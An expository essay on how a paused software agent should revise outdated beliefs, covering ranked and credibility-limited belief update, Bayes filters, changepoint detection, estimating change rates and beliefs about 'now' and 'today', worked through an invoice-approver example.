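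Boutilier's 1995 model treats observations as true, so it doesn't directly cover a forged message. His later *A Unified Model of Qualitative Belief Change* extends it to unreliable observations. A simple way to include them is to treat the arrival of the message as the observation and to rank the possibility that its content is false. Suppose the invoice agent uses these ranks, which are invented for illustration:

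| Explanation | The note in March | During the pause | The message | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa handed over to Malik | Right (0) | Handover (1) | True (0) | 1 |
| Malik was the approver all along | Wrong (2) | Nothing (0) | True (0) | 2 |
| Rosa is still the approver | Right (0) | Nothing (0) | Mistaken or forged (3) | 3 |
| A third person was the approver in March and handed over to Malik | Wrong (2) | Handover (1) | True (0) | 3 |

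The agent should conclude that Rosa handed over to Malik. If the message had arrived six seconds after the agent wrote its note, a handover might have rank 5, and the best explanation would be that the note was wrong. The agent can also change its mind about the past later. If it finds a reliable staff list from February that names Malik as approver, the only explanation that still fits is that the note was wrong.

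If a handover had rank 2 instead of 1, the top two explanations would tie. The agent could still send today's invoice to Malik, but it should ask before relying on the approvals Rosa gave in February.

The result depends on the ranks. Almeida and Casals note that AGM theory gives little guidance on how to obtain such orderings from users, data or experts. Boutilier argues that people find it easier to judge an event's likelihood and effects than to rank changes in the world directly. But his model keeps the ranks of events fixed, so an agent that underestimates how often approvers change can't correct this within the model.

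Ranks also work badly over long pauses if the agent adds up the ranks day by day. "Nothing happens" has rank 0 each day, so 184 uneventful days still add up to 0, while a single handover costs at least 1. Before the message arrives, the agent would be as sure of Rosa after ten years as after a day. With probabilities, the small daily chances of a handover add up. An agent that uses ranks has to treat the pause as a single step and give a handover a lower rank the longer the pause lasts. Boutilier acknowledges that the plausibility of a sequence may not depend only on its individual steps.

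### Refusing an incredible report

The theories so far mostly require the agent to accept new information. Credibility-limited update, developed by Fermé and colleagues, relaxes this requirement by giving each possible world w a set C_w of worlds that could credibly follow from it. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (Aravanis and Koutras, July 2026) extends the idea so that an agent can accept part of a report.

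They use an example about a cup. The agent thinks the cup is either on the table, full and intact; on the floor, empty and intact; or on the floor, empty and broken. A robot has instructions to put the cup on the table and fill it, and the agent updates by "the cup is on the table and full". A broken cup can't hold anything and can't become whole again. If the cup was intact, all the methods lead to a full cup on the table. They differ if it was broken:

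| Method | What the agent believes happened if the cup was broken |
|---|---|
| Katsuno and Mendelzon's update | The cup is on the table, broken and full, which is impossible. |
| Credibility-limited update | The agent drops this case and concludes that the cup is intact. |
| Consistent credibility-limited update | The cup is still on the floor, broken and empty. |
| Selective credibility-limited update | The cup is on the table, broken and empty. |

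In the selective method, f_w(φ) is the part of the report φ that the agent accepts if the world was w. For each world w it thought possible, the agent moves to the most plausible worlds in C_w where f_w(φ) is true, then pools the results. The method must meet conditions F1 to F4, and F5 and F6 define stricter versions.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | φ ⊨ f_w(φ) | The agent accepts nothing that the report doesn't imply. |
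| F2 | If φ ≡ ψ, then f_w(φ) ≡ f_w(ψ) | Wording makes no difference. |
| F3 | f_w(f_w(φ)) ≡ f_w(φ) | The agent doesn't weaken the accepted part any further. |
| F4 | If φ is true in some world in C_w, then f_w(φ) ≡ φ | If the whole report is credible, the agent accepts all of it. |
| F5 | If φ is consistent, f_w(φ) is true in some world in C_w | The accepted part is itself credible. |
| F6 | No ψ true in some world in C_w has φ ⊨ ψ, ψ ⊨ f_w(φ) and f_w(φ) ⊭ ψ | The agent doesn't weaken the report more than necessary. |

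The benefit is that the agent can believe the robot moved a broken cup without believing the robot filled it. But the six conditions don't require this, since Aravanis and Koutras prove that the consistent method, which leaves the broken cup on the floor, can also satisfy them. With that method, the agent accepts only "either the cup is on the table and full, or everything is as it was". The agent therefore needs some reason beyond the six conditions to accept one part of a report over another.

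The right response also depends on where the information came from. If the agent only knows what the robot was told to do, partial success is a sensible guess. If a reliable camera shows a full cup on the table, the agent should conclude that the cup was never broken, which is the result credibility-limited update gives.

These methods offer little protection against forgery, because they treat a change as "credible" if it could have happened, no matter who reports it. A handover from Rosa to Malik is possible, so F4 requires the agent to believe a forged message about it. An impossible claim in a message should also make the agent more suspicious of the rest, but the selective method can accept the rest without any added doubt.

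The opposite risk is that the agent rejects true news, as language models sometimes do. Suppose its developer took the list of possible approvers from the March staff directory, and Malik joined in May. C_w would then contain no world in which Malik approves payments, so the agent would keep sending invoices to Rosa. Further messages wouldn't help, because C_w doesn't depend on the amount of evidence. The risk grows with the length of the pause, since more will have happened that looked impossible when the developer made the list.

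It is safer to exclude only changes that can't happen, such as a broken cup becoming whole, and to give surprising changes a high rank. If Malik's appointment has rank 4 and a false message has rank 3, one message reporting the appointment isn't enough to convince the agent. If two independent messages report it, both would have to be false for Malik not to have been appointed, for a total rank of 6, so the agent should accept that Malik approves payments.

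## How quickly should confidence in an old belief fall?

An agent that uses probabilities instead of ranks can lower its confidence a little for every month of a pause. How far confidence should drop depends mainly on the change rate, the probability per unit of time that a fact of a given kind stops being true. The standard way to calculate the drop is the Bayes filter, which engineers use to track things that change between measurements, such as a moving robot's position.

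### Predict, then condition

The Bayes filter alternates between two steps. In the prediction step, the agent adjusts its credence (its degree of confidence, from 0 to 1) for how the world may have changed since its last information, without any new evidence. In the conditioning step, it adjusts its credence for what it now observes. Prediction generalizes imaging to events with uncertain effects, so the filter combines the probabilistic versions of update and revision.

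Take a fact that can switch between true and false. Let c be the agent's credence that it is true, λ the change rate per month, and μ the return rate, the probability per month that the fact becomes true again if it is false. After a month without news, the agent's credence should be

c′ = c × (1 − λ) + (1 − c) × μ.

Here c × (1 − λ) covers the possibility that the fact was true and stayed true, and (1 − c) × μ the possibility that it was false and became true. If evidence e then arrives, the agent conditions on it:

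c″ = c′ × P(e | true) / [c′ × P(e | true) + (1 − c′) × P(e | false)].

If nothing arrives, the agent repeats the prediction step for the next month. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments*, give the version for a fact with any number of possible values, such as the name of the person who approves payments:

P_new(i) ∝ P(e | i) × the sum over all values j of P(j changes to i) × P_old(j),

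where ∝ means that the agent scales the results so that they add up to one. A value that stays the same counts as "changing" to itself.

### Old beliefs drift toward the base rate

Without evidence, credence does not generally drift toward 0.5, which would represent complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question. It drifts toward

b = μ / (λ + μ),

the share of the time that the fact is true in the long run, or its base rate. At that value, the probability moving from "true" to "false" each month equals the probability moving back. Each prediction step multiplies the distance between c and b by 1 − λ − μ, so after n months

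cₙ = b + (c₀ − b) × (1 − λ − μ)ⁿ.

Wu, Ding and Huang (2026), in *ERRAND*, prove the equivalent formula in continuous time for facts that an agent has stored.

Suppose an agent has a reliable note that the office printer is out of order. Each day, a broken printer has a 0.24 chance of being repaired and a working one has a 0.01 chance of breaking down. The base rate of "out of order" is therefore 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.24) = 0.04. Even if nobody reports a repair, the agent's credence that the printer is still out of order should fall from 1 to 0.76 after a day, about 0.17 after a week, and 0.04 after six months.

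Wu and colleagues compared earlier memory systems for agents and found that many leave out the return rate, μ. With μ = 0, the base rate is zero and the agent eventually presumes every stored fact false. They tested the effect with a small language model in a simulated world where paths close and reopen and prices move in and out of bands. Setting μ to zero in their method cut the success rate from 71.3% to 66.3%. The simulation was built with facts that return, so the loss would be smaller for facts that rarely do.

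### Rosa and Malik, with numbers

Suppose the invoice agent's credence in "Rosa approves payments" is 0.95 when its operator pauses it. The approver changes with probability 0.02 a month. For now, assume that a wrong note stays wrong, so μ = 0. After six months, the agent's credence should be

0.95 × 0.98⁶ ≈ 0.84.

Then it reads the message about Malik. Suppose a message contradicting the note appears with probability 0.9 if the note is false and 0.05 if it is true. The agent can now compare the three explanations directly:

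| Explanation | Before the message | Chance of such a message | Product | After the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa still approves payments, and the message is mistaken or forged | 0.842 | 0.05 | 0.042 | 0.23 |
| The note was wrong all along | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.24 |
| The approver has changed since March | 0.108 | 0.90 | 0.098 | 0.53 |

Each final figure is its product divided by the sum of all three products, which is about 0.185. An agent that ignored the elapsed time would start at 0.95 and end at 0.51, so it would still lean slightly toward Rosa. It would also assign the remaining 0.49 entirely to an error in the note, because it doesn't allow for change.

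The ranks in the earlier version of this example also favoured a handover, but the agent using them believed in it outright. With probabilities, the agent considers a handover only slightly more likely than not. Whether it should act on them depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort checking would take.

Assuming that a wrong note stays wrong makes little difference over six months. A wrong note could become true only if whoever held the job handed it to Rosa. If that happens with probability 0.005 a month, credence after six months is 0.844 instead of 0.842. After ten years it is 0.24 instead of 0.08, because credence approaches a base rate of 0.2 instead of zero. The split between "wrong all along" and "changed since" would also need another case, in which the note was wrong in March and came true later.

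The agent can use the same numbers to estimate whether the invoice that Rosa signed on 10 June had valid approval. There is a 0.23 chance that she still has the job and a 0.23 chance that she gave it up after that date, so the chance that she was the approver on 10 June is about 0.46.

A missing announcement can also change the answer. Suppose the company announces nine out of ten handovers by email, and the agent finds no announcement from the past six months. That absence raises its credence in the note from 0.84 to 0.93. If it then reads the message about Malik, the most likely explanation becomes that the note was wrong all along (0.46), followed by a mistaken or forged message (0.43), with only 0.10 for a change.

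These calculations assume that pieces of evidence are independent of each other, given who the true approver is. Two messages from the same confused colleague are not independent, so an agent that counted both in full would become far too confident.

### How certain can an agent remain?

Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, rewrote the filter in a form that shows how much old evidence should count. They considered two alternatives that switch in either direction with the same probability H per step. Let L be the logarithm of the odds in favour of one alternative. The rule is

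Lₙ = ψ(Lₙ₋₁, H) + the strength of the new evidence,

where ψ is the old belief after discounting and the strength of the evidence is the logarithm of P(e | one alternative) ÷ P(e | the other). If H = 0, the agent carries over the old belief in full. If H = 0.5, the past is irrelevant and only the newest observation counts. In between, the discounted belief can never exceed log[(1 − H) / H], however much evidence the agent has collected.

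With H = 0.02 a month, the limit is odds of 49 to 1, or a credence of 0.98. Suppose an agent has seen ten confirmations of a fact, each favouring it by 18 to 1, the same strength as the message about Malik. If the world never changed, it would take ten equally strong contradictions to cancel them out. At this rate of change, two contradictions in successive months bring credence down to about 0.13. The ten confirmations are still good evidence about the past, but they can't show whether the fact has changed since the last one.

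Glaze and colleagues also tested whether people reason this way. Participants saw a star on a screen and judged which of two triangles had produced it. The source switched at a rate that differed between blocks of trials, and nobody told participants the rates. Their choices implied estimates of the switching rate that followed the real rates fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.72, although they did not fully adapt.

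### Sudden breaks and slow drift

Credence can fall gradually even when the fact itself would change all at once. Rosa would hand over on a particular day, and the agent's credence declines smoothly only because the agent doesn't know which day, or whether she has handed over at all.

Other things, such as prices, do drift. Suppose a supplier charged €100 for a part in March and its price typically moves about €2 a month, up or down. In September the agent's best estimate is still €100, but its uncertainty has grown to about €4.90 (2 × √6). When the quantities follow normal distributions and change linearly, the Bayes filter becomes the Kalman filter, which does this calculation. When the agent sees a new price, it moves its estimate part of the way toward that price, and further if the old estimate has become very uncertain.

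That kind of averaging works badly after a sudden break. If a supplier used to deliver in three days and now takes nine, the average of the two describes neither period. The agent needs to recognise the break and stop using the earlier deliveries. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a way to do this as data arrive. The agent keeps a probability for every possible "run length" r, the time since the last break, and updates them all with each new observation x, so it doesn't have to decide outright whether a break has occurred.

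For each r, the current pattern may continue:

P(run length r + 1, all data) = P(run length r, earlier data) × P(x | last r observations) × (1 − H(r)).

Or it may end, so that the next observation starts a new run:

An agent can estimate whether the world has just changed by tracking the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. A run length of 0 means a change has just occurred, and its joint probability with the data is P(run length 0, all data) = the sum over all r of P(run length r, earlier data) × P(x | last r observations) × H(r), where x is the newest observation and H(r) is the probability that a run that has lasted r observations ends now.

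H(r) is the hazard function, the probability that a run of length r ends at this point. If breaks are equally likely at any time, it is a constant, one divided by the average length of a run. Finally, the agent divides the results by their sum to turn them into probabilities. *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection* (2021) points out that this recursion is essentially the same as the standard method for models with a hidden, changing state. It is a Bayes filter whose hidden state is the run length.

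Suppose the supplier has delivered forty orders in about three days each, and the agent expects such patterns to last fifty orders on average. Before the next delivery, the agent assigns probability 0.98 to the old pattern continuing and 0.02 to a new one starting. The delivery takes nine days. If a nine-day delivery had probability 0.001 under the old pattern and 0.05 under an unknown new one, multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.00098 and 0.001, so a break in the pattern is now about as likely as not. The following delivery takes ten days. This may have probability 0.2 if a slower pattern began with the previous order, but only 0.002 if the old one continues. The agent should now be about 98% confident that the break came just before the nine-day delivery.

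To predict the next delivery, the agent makes a separate forecast for each run length, using only the data since that possible break, and averages the forecasts by probability. Almost all the weight is now on a run of two deliveries, so the forty earlier ones hardly matter. The agent keeps them, though, and they would count again if later evidence showed that the two slow deliveries were a fluke. Because the forecast now rests mostly on two deliveries, it moves back toward the agent's prior, which is what it expected of suppliers in general before it knew this one. Adams and MacKay saw this effect in 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, where forecast uncertainty jumped each time the drill reached a different layer of rock.

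An agent that discards the earlier data assumes that the new state is unrelated to the old one. Radillo and colleagues object that this can't be right when there are only a few possible states. If Rosa and Malik are the only possible approvers and Rosa has handed over, the agent can work out that Malik is the new approver only because it remembers that Rosa was the old one. The Bayes filter keeps this information, so it is the better choice for facts like this one. Change-point detection is better suited to quantities such as delivery times, which could take almost any new value after a change of supplier manager or warehouse.

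Real quantities may both jump and drift. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) notes that most methods assume one or the other, and proposes a method that allows for both. It tracks the time since the last jump and, between jumps, lets the values drift while pulling them back toward an average. An agent can also restart only partially. *A unifying framework for generalised Bayesian online learning in non-stationary environments* (2024) gives a rule that mixes the old estimate with the prior, weighting the old estimate in proportion to the probability that no jump occurred. The agent starts afresh only if that probability falls below a threshold.

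### Where change rates come from

The most direct source is a count of past changes. If an agent has records of a months with a change and b months without one, and initially considered all rates equally likely, its estimate of the rate should be

(a + 1) / (a + b + 2).

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which Radillo and colleagues use to represent uncertainty about the rate. Two handovers in 100 months give an estimate of 0.029 a month. No handovers in 120 months give 0.008, but no handovers in 12 months give 0.07, because one year without a handover is weak evidence of stability. When the agent can't observe the changes directly, it must track a joint probability for the present state and the number of changes so far. In both cases the agent can learn from experience, unlike an agent with fixed ranks for events.

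A newly deployed agent usually has no such records and has to start from what is typical for the kind of fact:

| Kind of fact | How it changes | What happens to an old belief |
|---|---|---|
| Physical constants, such as the radius of the Earth | Practically never | It doesn't age, so contrary evidence means that either the belief or the evidence is wrong. |
| Office-holders | In one step, often on a known date | Credence falls slowly, or suddenly when a term or contract ends. |
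| Software versions | In one direction, at very different speeds for different programs | "This is the latest version" hardly ever becomes true again. |
| Prices | Often, and mostly by small amounts | The exact figure soon becomes wrong, but a rough range may hold for much longer. |

How quickly confidence should fall also depends on how precisely the agent states its belief. "The part costs €100" can become false within a week, while "the part costs between €80 and €120" may hold for years. Similarly, "someone in finance approves payments" will probably stay true longer than "Rosa approves payments".

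A constant rate poorly describes changes that follow a calendar. A US president's term lasts 48 months, so a constant monthly rate would make an agent too doubtful for most of the term and far too confident at the end. The hazard function in change-point detection can handle this because it can depend on the time since the last change. But the agent then needs to know when the president took office as well as when it last checked.

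Databases that record when facts changed can supply rates of change for many facts at once. *HALO* (2025) estimates half-lives from the intervals between past updates and filters out facts whose weight has fallen below a threshold. A fact with a 2% chance of changing each month has a half-life of about 34 months. The choice of facts can bias such estimates. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on heads of government, head coaches, chairs and owners because these change often and the public database Wikidata records when they changed. Rates taken from that collection would be too high for most other facts.

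*Many Steps into One* (2026) found slower change. It tracked the answers to 4,304 questions of 72 kinds, most of them picked because their answers change, in yearly versions of a Wikidata-derived database from 1993 to 2016. On average, only 43.6 answers changed each year, or about 1%. The true figure may be higher, since only 7.4% of the facts in the database had dates.

An agent can also use a belief's content to estimate how quickly the belief will go out of date. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained language models to predict how long a statement would stay true. Predicting how long LeBron James will play for his current team, for example, requires knowing that he is a basketball player and that players change teams every few years. The models' predictions were within three years of the correct duration for 65% of the test facts,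 compared with 11% for a guess based on the average. Zhang and Choi then lowered a question-answering system's confidence whenever its knowledge was older than the predicted duration, which cut the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy by 50 to 60%. The test favoured this method because 48% of the answers had changed between 2018 and 2021, far more than would change in an ordinary set of facts.

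### Why an average rate can mislead

An accurate average rate of change can still give wrong forecasts if some facts change more often than others. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed about 19,000 entries in the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which agents find and use outside tools. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. If every entry had the same daily chance of changing, 35.8% would have changed at least once within 30 days, but only 11.9% did. Over 89 days, 73% would have changed and 19% did, although the 89-day measurement comes from fewer separate periods.

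The daily rate was correct, but the same entries kept changing. Three-quarters of the entries that Bharti observed often enough never changed, and the most active 5% produced 61% of all changes.

The same thing could happen with approvers. Suppose three-quarters of companies never change their approver, and the rest do so with probability 0.08 a month. The average monthly probability is 0.02, as in the running example. After six months, about 90% of approvers are still in place, close to the 89% expected from a uniform rate of 0.02. After five years, 75% are still in place, far more than the expected 30%. An agent can therefore use the average after a short pause but not after a long one.

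This also explains why a fact that has lasted a long time is often less likely to change soon. The changeable facts drop out early, and the stable ones are left. Karhade (2026), in *Not All Memories Age the Same*, estimated this with the formula

S(t) = exp(−(t/τ)^κ),

where S(t) is the probability that a value is still current after time t, and τ sets the time scale. If κ = 1, the rate is constant. If κ is below 1, old values are safer than new ones, and if it is above 1, they are more likely to change. Karhade found values below 1 for every group of Wikipedia content with recorded changes and for nine of ten groups of simulated medical records. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which doctors give for a limited course.

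These results are better evidence of the pattern than of actual rates. The opening sentences of Wikipedia articles had a median lifetime of 43 days, but editors often reword sentences that are still true. The medical lifetimes partly reflect how the simulator's designers expected patients to behave.

Karhade's remedy is to estimate rates at several levels. The agent gives a new fact the rate for its kind, then adjusts that rate for the setting and, as data accumulate, for the individual case. A blood pressure reading, for example, goes out of date faster in intensive care than at a routine appointment. Bharti's figures support using individual histories where they exist. Descriptions that had changed before were 4.8 times as likely to change again in the next period. But only 5% of entries had such a history, so an agent would have to rely on the general rate for most of them.

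### What goes wrong when the rate is wrong

In the running example, a tenfold error in the rate leads to very different conclusions from the same message:

| Assumed change rate per month | Credence in the note before the message | After the message | Wrong all along | Changed since |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.53 |
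| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.92 |

If the assumed rate is too low, the agent trusts the old note too much. When it does doubt the note, it tends to assume there was an error in March, so it also doubts Rosa's February approvals and everything else from the same briefing. If the rate is too high, the agent stops trusting the note before anyone has contradicted it. It also becomes easy to deceive. At 0.2 a month, the agent assigns a probability of only 0.02 to a message being mistaken or forged, so it would readily believe someone pretending to be Malik's colleague.

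Even the correct rate involves a tradeoff. Kilpatrick, Holmes and colleagues (2018) explain in *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* that an ideal observer who rightly expects few changes will adapt slowly when one occurs. But according to *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019), such an observer can combine evidence over a longer period and eventually becomes more accurate than one in a fast-changing environment.

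Wu and colleagues used a simulated world of software tools to test how misjudging the rate at which facts change affects success. A policy that rechecked facts on a fixed schedule based on published half-lives succeeded 68.3% of the time when the world changed slowly, but only 46.7% when it changed ten times as fast. The success rate of a policy given the true rate of change fell only from 71.7% to 70.4%. At the fastest rate, the fixed schedule did worse than rechecking without any estimate of rates, which succeeded 62.5% of the time.

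Lowering confidence in every belief at the same rate can be worse than ignoring age. In a synthetic database, Karhade compared ways of ranking stored facts to put current ones first. On a scale from 0 to 1, ranking without regard to age scored 0.274, while a single decay rate scored 0.015 because it pushed permanent facts down the list for being old. Separate rates for different kinds of fact scored between 0.24 and 0.26, and slightly increased the share of current facts among the top ten results, from 0.248 to as much as 0.266. The test gives a strong reason to avoid a single rate, but only weak evidence that well-chosen rates work better than ignoring age.

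Decay rates that a system learns automatically may not differ between classes of belief. *CAPTURE* (2026), a memory system for users' preferences, assigns a separate decay rate to each of three classes. When the system learned these rates together with its other settings, the rates converged toward a single value. The system then followed genuine changes in preference 3.1 percentage points less often.

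The agent should also measure a belief's age from the date of the latest evidence that confirms it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a decay formula, inspired by theories of human forgetting, that instead counts the time since the agent last retrieved a memory. This may help keep frequently used notes easy to retrieve, but retrieving a note doesn't show whether it is true. An agent that reads "Rosa approves payments" every morning would restart the count each time without learning anything about Rosa. If the agent took Rosa's name from a staff list dated January, its belief was already two months old when the operator paused the agent in March.

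## What happens to beliefs about "now" and "today" when time passes?

Some beliefs become false at a known time, so an agent doesn't need to estimate how quickly they go out of date. If an agent believes on 1 March that "today is 1 March", that belief becomes false at midnight, even if the agent learns nothing and nothing else changes. "The audit is tomorrow" becomes false at the same moment, although the audit is still on 2 March. These are indexical beliefs, which people express with words such as "now", "today" or "here", and their truth depends on when or where someone holds them.

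An agent needs indexical beliefs, such as beliefs about "now" and "today", even if it knows the dates of events. Perry, in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), describes a professor who wants to be on time for a meeting and has believed all along that it starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he comes to believe that the meeting starts now. Similarly, an agent that knows an invoice is due on 1 September has no reason to pay it today unless it also believes that today is 1 September.

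### Does Rip Van Winkle keep his belief?

In *Demonstratives*, the philosopher David Kaplan (1989) asked what it takes to keep a belief first expressed with "today". He distinguished the content of a sentence from its character. If someone says "Today is a nice day" on Tuesday, the content is that Tuesday is a nice day. The character is the rule that "today" refers to the day the speaker says it. "Yesterday was a nice day", said on Wednesday, has the same content but a different character.

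Believing the same content later isn't enough to keep a belief. In Kaplan's example, a man thinks "His pants are on fire", realises he is looking at himself, and thinks "My pants are on fire". Later he wrongly decides he was looking at someone else. He still believes the original content, since the pants he saw were his own, but he has changed his mind. Keeping the same character doesn't preserve a belief either, because "Today is a nice day" is about Tuesday when thought on Tuesday and about Wednesday when thought on Wednesday.

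Gottlob Frege suggested in 1918 that the next day, the speaker should replace "today" with "yesterday". Kaplan objected with the case of Rip Van Winkle, the story character who sleeps for twenty years and thinks he has slept for one day. When Rip wakes and says "Yesterday was a nice day", "yesterday" refers to a day he slept through. If keeping a belief requires the correct replacement, Rip lost his belief by losing track of time. Kaplan found this strange and left the problem open.

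Perry (1997), in *Rip Van Winkle and other characters*, replied that it is "remarkably easy to retain a belief". In Perry's view, Rip fails to update the belief, but he can still think of the same day as "the day I remember" or, if his memories fade, as "the day this belief was acquired".

Gareth Evans took the opposite view, that keeping such a belief requires keeping track of time. He saw nothing strange in this, since someone who loses track of an object can't keep his original beliefs about it either. For Evans, then, Rip is mistaken when he thinks he has kept his belief.

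Evans's condition seems too strict. Bozickovic's *Do Characters Play a Cognitive Role?* (2005) describes a man who thinks "Today is a nice day" at 11:58 p.m. and three minutes later can't tell whether midnight has passed. He no longer knows whether to say "today" or "yesterday", but he surely still believes what he believed three minutes earlier. Bozickovic also objects to Perry's answer, because Rip has no reason to fall back on "the day I remember" when he doesn't know that "yesterday" no longer refers to the day he means. For Bozickovic, Rip keeps the belief because he remembers the day, whatever words he would use for it.

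Perry and Evans agree that Rip's "yesterday" refers to the wrong day, which is the error that would mislead an agent. Software can also provide Perry's second fallback, "the day this belief was acquired", as a note's creation date. An agent that reads "Today is a nice day" in an undated note can still think about the day it was written, but it can't tell what date that was.

The creation date matters even more for notes about the future. *Belief Retention* (Bozickovic, 2015) adopts Perry's term "sourceless" for beliefs such as "Tomorrow will be beautiful", which people form before experiencing the day in question. Someone who misremembers when he formed such a belief has no memory of the day itself to correct him. Likewise, an agent that has the wrong creation date for the note "The audit is tomorrow" has no memory of the audit to correct it.

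### Why conditioning can't model the passage of time

Conditioning never lowers a probability of 1. If P(A) = 1, then P(A and E) = P(E), so P(A | E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = 1 for any evidence E that the agent gave a probability above zero. An agent that updates only by conditioning and is certain on 1 March that "today is 1 March" would therefore stay certain of it after the date changed. If it later saw the date 1 September on a calendar it was sure was right, conditioning would give no answer, because the agent had given that observation a probability of zero and the formula would divide by zero.

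Leaving a little room for doubt about the date doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the agent has just talked to Rosa and gives "today is 1 March" a probability of 0.999 and "today is 1 September" a probability of 0.001. Six months later, it sees from the calendar that it is 1 September. Conditioning gives the correct date, but it also leads the agent to conclude that it talked to Rosa on 1 September, as if its original belief about the date had been wrong and no time had passed.

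Someone who is certain that it is January will soon believe that it is February. Conditioning leaves out this kind of change, which Bradley's *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs or Tom Bayes Meets John Perry* (2007) calls "belief mutation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) reports a general consensus that conditioning needs to be amended or supplemented for such beliefs. The same is true of Jeffrey's rule, a version of conditioning for uncertain evidence.

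Wolfgang Schwarz's *How to change one's mind* (2008) distinguishes learning something about one's present situation, which calls for conditioning, from moving into a new situation and adjusting one's beliefs to the move. Schwarz notes that logicians in the tradition of Katsuno and Mendelzon call the second kind of belief change "update". A belief about today's date can need updating even if nothing has changed except the agent's own position in time.

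### Losing track of time affects other beliefs

Uncertainty about the time can also distort beliefs that aren't indexical. Frank Arntzenius showed this in *Some Problems for Conditionalization and Reflection* (2003) with an example he credits to John Collins. A prisoner knows that someone has tossed a fair coin. If it landed heads, the lights in his cell go off at midnight; if tails, they stay on. He has two clocks that run perfectly, but one is an hour ahead of the other, and he thinks each is equally likely to be right. Later, clock A reads 11:30 p.m., clock B reads 12:30 a.m., and the lights are on.

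| Coin | Correct clock | Would the lights be on? | Credence at the start | Credence now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | B | No | 1/4 | 0 |
| Tails | A | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails | B | Yes | 1/4 | 1/3 |

His credence in heads has fallen from 1/2 to 1/3. If clock A is right, it isn't midnight yet and he has learned nothing about the coin from the lights. He reasoned correctly from what he knew, but in that case someone who knew the time would still have a credence of 1/2.

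The prisoner could have foreseen this. At 11:30 p.m. the lights are certain to be on. If clock A is right, his credence in heads at that time will be 1/3. If clock B is right, the clocks will read 10:30 and 11:30, and his credence will still be 1/2. His expected credence at 11:30 p.m. is the average of the two, 5/12, but his credence now is 1/2. This violates the reflection principle, which requires a person's present credence to equal their expected credence at any given later time. The prisoner has forgotten nothing and made no error, and Arntzenius traces the violation to his uncertainty about the time.

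Uncertainty about the date also affects how an agent should interpret silence. Suppose a supplier will complain on 5 March if a payment hasn't arrived, and the agent initially thinks it equally likely that the payment arrived or went missing. It finds no complaint, but it can't tell whether today is 4 March or 6 March and gives each date a probability of 1/2. Its credence that the payment is missing should drop to 1/3. If today is in fact 4 March, the supplier wouldn't have complained yet either way, so the agent has become more confident that the payment arrived only because it doesn't know the date.

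### Shift first, then condition

Schwarz's repair moves each possibility forward in time before the agent conditions on anything. Schwarz writes the rule as

P₂(A) = P₁(+A | +E).

P₁ stands for the agent's old credences, P₂ for its new ones, and E for everything it learns at the later time. The plus sign means "at the next point when new information arrives". The agent's new credence in "it is Monday" should equal its old credence that it would be Monday when information next arrived, given that this information would be E. With this rule, an agent that was certain on Sunday that it was Sunday can become certain that it is Monday. Schwarz argues in *Changing minds in a changing world* (2012) that the well-known arguments for conditioning lead to this combined rule once beliefs about one's own position are included.

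The agent may not know how much time has passed. Schwarz's *Belief update* (2016) extends the shift to this case by spreading each possibility over the times it may have led to:

Shifted credence in (w, t) = the sum over all intervals i of P(i) × old credence in (w, t − i),

where w is a possible world, t is a time, and P(i) is the probability that the interval i has passed. Schwarz recognises this as a general form of imaging. It is also the prediction step of the Bayes filter, applied to the agent's own place in time.

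Suppose an agent is certain that it is Sunday, 1 March 2026, when its operator pauses it. When it resumes, it assigns a probability of 0.8 to one day having passed, which would make today Monday, and 0.2 to two days, which would make it Tuesday. It then finds a weekly report in the mailbox. The report usually goes out on Tuesday morning, so the agent would expect to find it with probability 0.9 on a Tuesday and 0.05 on a Monday.

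| Today is | Before the pause | After the shift | Chance of finding the report | Product | After conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 1 March | 1 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Monday, 2 March | 0 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Tuesday, 3 March | 0 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The agent should now think it is probably Tuesday. Conditioning without the shift would have left it certain that it was Sunday, whether or not it received the report. Suppose the agent noted before the pause that the audit was "tomorrow", and is sure that this was correct. The probability is then 0.18 that the audit is today and 0.82 that it was yesterday. The agent is still as sure as before that the audit's date is 2 March.

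The result depends on the probabilities the agent gives to the possible intervals. Schwarz mentions an "inner sense" as one possible source of these probabilities for people, but a model needs a clock reading or other clues. If the agent uses the weekly report to estimate the length of the pause, it shouldn't also condition on the report, because that would count the same evidence twice. Conditioning also can't raise a probability of zero, such as the one Rip gave to twenty years, so the agent should give very long pauses some probability.

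Many philosophers think that a person's beliefs about the time should depend only on the evidence available at that moment, whatever the person believed before. This works well for an agent that can read a reliable clock, but less well if the agent loses access to the clock. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that when evidence about one's position in time gets worse, one should keep the beliefs that the better evidence supported. An agent that read a clock at noon and lost access to it a minute later should still believe that it is shortly after noon.

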